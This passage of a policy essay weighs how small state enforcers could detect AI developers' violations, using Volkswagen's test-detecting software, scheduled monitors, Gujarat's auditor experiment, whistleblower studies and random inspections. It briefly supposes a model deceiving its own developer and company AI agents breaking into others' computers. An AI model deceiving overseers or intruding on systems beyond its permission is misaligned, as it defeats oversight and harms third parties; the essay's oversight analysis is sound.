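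### How Volkswagen's fraud came out

Volkswagen hid its diesel emissions from regulators for years. In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University, working for the nonprofit International Council on Clean Transportation, drove three diesel cars with portable equipment that measured their exhaust. On the road, one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit for nitrogen oxides and another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit, although both had passed in the laboratory.

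The California Air Resources Board, a state agency with its own engineers and test laboratory, began investigating alongside the Environmental Protection Agency. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars for a software update in December 2014. The board's engineers tested updated cars and found their emissions were still too high. The regulators then refused to approve the company's 2016 diesel models for sale until it explained the excess emissions. In August 2015 a Volkswagen employee, against supervisors' instructions, told the board that the cars behaved differently during tests. In September the company formally admitted that it had installed software that recognized laboratory tests and reduced emissions only during them. It pleaded guilty to federal crimes in 2017 and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties.

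The researchers didn't need Volkswagen's permission, since anyone could obtain and drive its cars. Outsiders can test a released AI model in much the same way, but they can't test an internal one. The researchers' results weren't enough on their own. Volkswagen spent more than a year offering explanations that a generalist lawyer might have accepted, and the board's engineers kept designing tests to check them.

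The Volkswagen case is good evidence that a state can have a technically strong enforcer if it pays for one. The board had more than a thousand employees and decades of experience with car makers. It also controlled what Volkswagen wanted most, permission to sell next year's cars. No state AI statute lets an enforcer withhold approval of a new model until the developer answers its questions.

### Checks that companies can see coming

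Eric Zou's *Unwatched Pollution* (2021) shows what can happen when people being monitored know the schedule. Many American air quality monitors measured fine particles only one day in six, on dates that the Environmental Protection Agency published in advance. Zou used satellite data to examine air quality on the other five days.

Pollution was about 1.6 percent lower on monitored days. Monitoring followed a six-day cycle, which doesn't line up with the week, so differences between weekdays and weekends can't explain the gap. The gap was larger when an area was at high risk of violating federal limits. Cities also issued more air quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local governments helped to time the reductions. The average effect was small, but the polluters and officials involved had only a published calendar to respond to.

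An annual AI audit could have the same weakness if the auditor looked only at how a developer was working during the audit. Banks similarly began adjusting their books before federal examiners came. But an AI auditor has an advantage over an air monitor, because computer records can show what happened months ago. If the auditor picked 20 days at random from the previous year and asked for the monitoring logs from each, the developer would gain little by behaving well only during the audit. This works only if the law requires developers to keep those logs.

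### Self-reports

Developers' incident reports cost the state almost nothing and can reveal events that no outsider would see. But a developer willing to hide an incident will not report it, and even an honest one may interpret the definition of an incident in its own favor.

*Coerced Confessions* (2008), by Jodi Short and Michael Toffel, examines when facilities disclose their own environmental violations to the federal government. Facilities were more likely to do so if regulators had recently inspected or penalized them, and if the government offered immunity for disclosed violations. Self-reporting therefore works best when regulators also have other ways to detect violations. California's AI developers face little of that pressure, because the state does not routinely inspect them and has not yet brought a penalty case under SB 53.

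The state also depends on the developer to be honest about dates, because California's 15-day reporting period starts at discovery. In the imagined case of the late report, if the company wrote that it had discovered the false monitoring records on March 30 instead of March 1, its April 10 report would appear to be on time. The state would need the engineers' messages, or an account from one of them, to learn the true date.

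Victims can provide a partial check, as Hugging Face did in July. But if a model deceived only its own developer, there would be no outside victim.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor can look inside the company, but one that wants to keep its client has a reason to report good news. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, tested a remedy in Gujarat, the Indian state where they also studied random inspections. Gujarat required polluting plants to hire private auditors to measure their emissions, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

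The researchers randomly put about half of 473 plants into a new system. They chose an auditor for each of these plants at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians repeated some of the auditors' measurements to check them, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particles, but independent measurements showed that 59 percent did. Auditors in the new system were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant had complied. The plants also reduced their pollution, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts.

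This evidence is unusually strong because the researchers assigned plants to the new system at random. They introduced most of the changes together, however, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. Emissions also have a true value that a second technician can measure, whereas two competent AI auditors may honestly disagree about whether a developer's safeguards are adequate. Repeating an AI audit would therefore expose carelessness more reliably than bias.

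Illinois has adopted only part of the Gujarat remedy. It limits auditors' conflicts of interest, but the developer still chooses the auditor and decides whether to rehire it the next year, so auditors still face the pressure that the experiment removed. The state could add audit fees to what it already charges large developers, assign the auditors itself, and pay a second team to recheck a few findings each year. That would need new legislation but only a small staff.

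The FRONTIER Act comes closer. It would let the Under Secretary order extra assessments to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings, much as Gujarat's technicians repeated measurements. A verification organization could also keep its license after a model it had assessed proved unsafe, if it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. This would give the organization a good reason to record the problems it finds.

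Developers would still choose and pay their verification organizations. The bill also protects licensed organizations from most lawsuits over a catastrophe. Only people who were seriously injured, or the families of those who died, could sue, and they would have to prove willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Organizations may need some immunity before they will take the job, since one disaster could bankrupt a small firm. But this immunity leaves loss of the license as the main penalty for careless work, and an Under Secretary would hesitate to revoke a license if only two or three organizations held one.

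Auditors need access as much as independence. The bill lets a large developer stop its annual compliance auditor from taking notes or copying documents. But a developer's restrictions on a verification organization must be reasonable and narrow, and the organization's report must describe any material limits on its access. Congress could give compliance auditors the same protections.

### Whistleblowers

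Employees can reveal what a company left out of its reports and kept from its auditors. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, examined how 216 alleged frauds at large American companies were exposed. Employees exposed 17 percent of them, outside auditors 10 percent and the Securities and Exchange Commission 7 percent. The study could not count frauds that nobody discovered, but it suggests that employees catch some that auditors and regulators miss.

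Money seemed to encourage employees to report fraud. In health care, where employees who expose fraud against the government can often collect a share of what it recovers, they revealed 41 percent of the cases, compared with 14 percent in other industries. But of the employees identified by name, 82 percent said that they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or seen their duties change significantly as a result.

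The Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of what it collects in cases worth more than $1 million. A similar reward would do little to encourage reporting under the frontier statutes. Thirty percent of SB 53's maximum penalty is $300,000, which is less than a year's pay for many people who would know about an incident. They could also lose company stock worth far more. Protection from retaliation and a safe way to report probably matter more to them.

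New York tried the second of these in September 2026, when Attorney General Letitia James asked workers at AI companies to report unsafe or illegal conduct through a confidential portal. The RAISE Act would not take effect until January, but according to Mondaq, James could already act on tips under the state's SHIELD Act, which requires companies to protect personal data, and the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers hacking. A worker who knew that a company's agents had broken into someone else's computers could therefore report it without waiting for the RAISE Act.

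The RAISE Act has no whistleblower protection of its own, so anyone who answers James's appeal has to rely on New York's general labor law. That law forbids retaliation against current and former employees who reasonably believe they are reporting illegal conduct or a substantial danger to public safety. It also usually requires them to try raising the problem with their employer first, with exceptions for cases such as imminent danger. Doing so may identify an engineer as the source of a tip, even if the portal keeps the tip confidential.

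Employees could also use the federal bill's confidential channel, but the Under Secretary would have to review only the reports that developers sent.

### Unannounced inspections

A company can't prepare for an inspection it doesn't know is coming. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries* (2012), by David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson, studied random inspections by California's workplace safety agency in dangerous industries. It matched 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that could have been chosen but weren't. Relative to the uninspected workplaces, injuries at the inspected ones fell by 9.4 percent and the cost of injuries by 26 percent.

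That result is more encouraging than the one from Gujarat, where extra random inspections mostly found small violations. California's inspectors visited workplaces where many hazards were visible and cheap to fix, such as a missing guard on a machine. Violations at an AI company would not be visible in the office, so an inspector would need access to the company's logs and enough skill to know which ones to open.

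No state frontier statute gives an enforcer a right to make such a visit. A company that receives a subpoena learns what the state wants and has time to respond. A legislature could authorize inspections, though in Marshall v. Barlow's (1978) the Supreme Court held that federal workplace inspectors need a warrant if an employer refuses them entry. They can get one without evidence of a particular violation, as long as they chose the workplace under a neutral plan. Inspectors with access to model weights would become a target for thieves, so the agency would need strong security.

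### Detection without a large agency

| Method | Best suited to finding | Works without a large agency? |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reports | Incidents that the developer is willing to admit | Yes, if someone reads them promptly |
| Whistleblowers | Hidden incidents and false dates | Yes, with a secure portal and legal protection |
| Outside tests of released models | Problems that ordinary users could encounter | Yes, but a disputed result needs government experts |
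| Audits | Departures from the developer's framework | Partly; someone must assign auditors and recheck their work |
| Unannounced inspections | Evidence that a company would otherwise tidy away | No |

A small office could probably prove the forty-day delay. If an engineer told the state attorney general that the company had known since March 1, one lawyer could subpoena the messages from that week and compare their dates with the report's.

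The same lawyer would make little progress if the company admitted the delay but claimed the incident had never been serious enough to report. Someone would then have to reconstruct what the model did and judge whether it had materially raised the risk of a catastrophe. California had engineers who could do the equivalent for a diesel engine, and they still took more than a year to reject Volkswagen's explanations.
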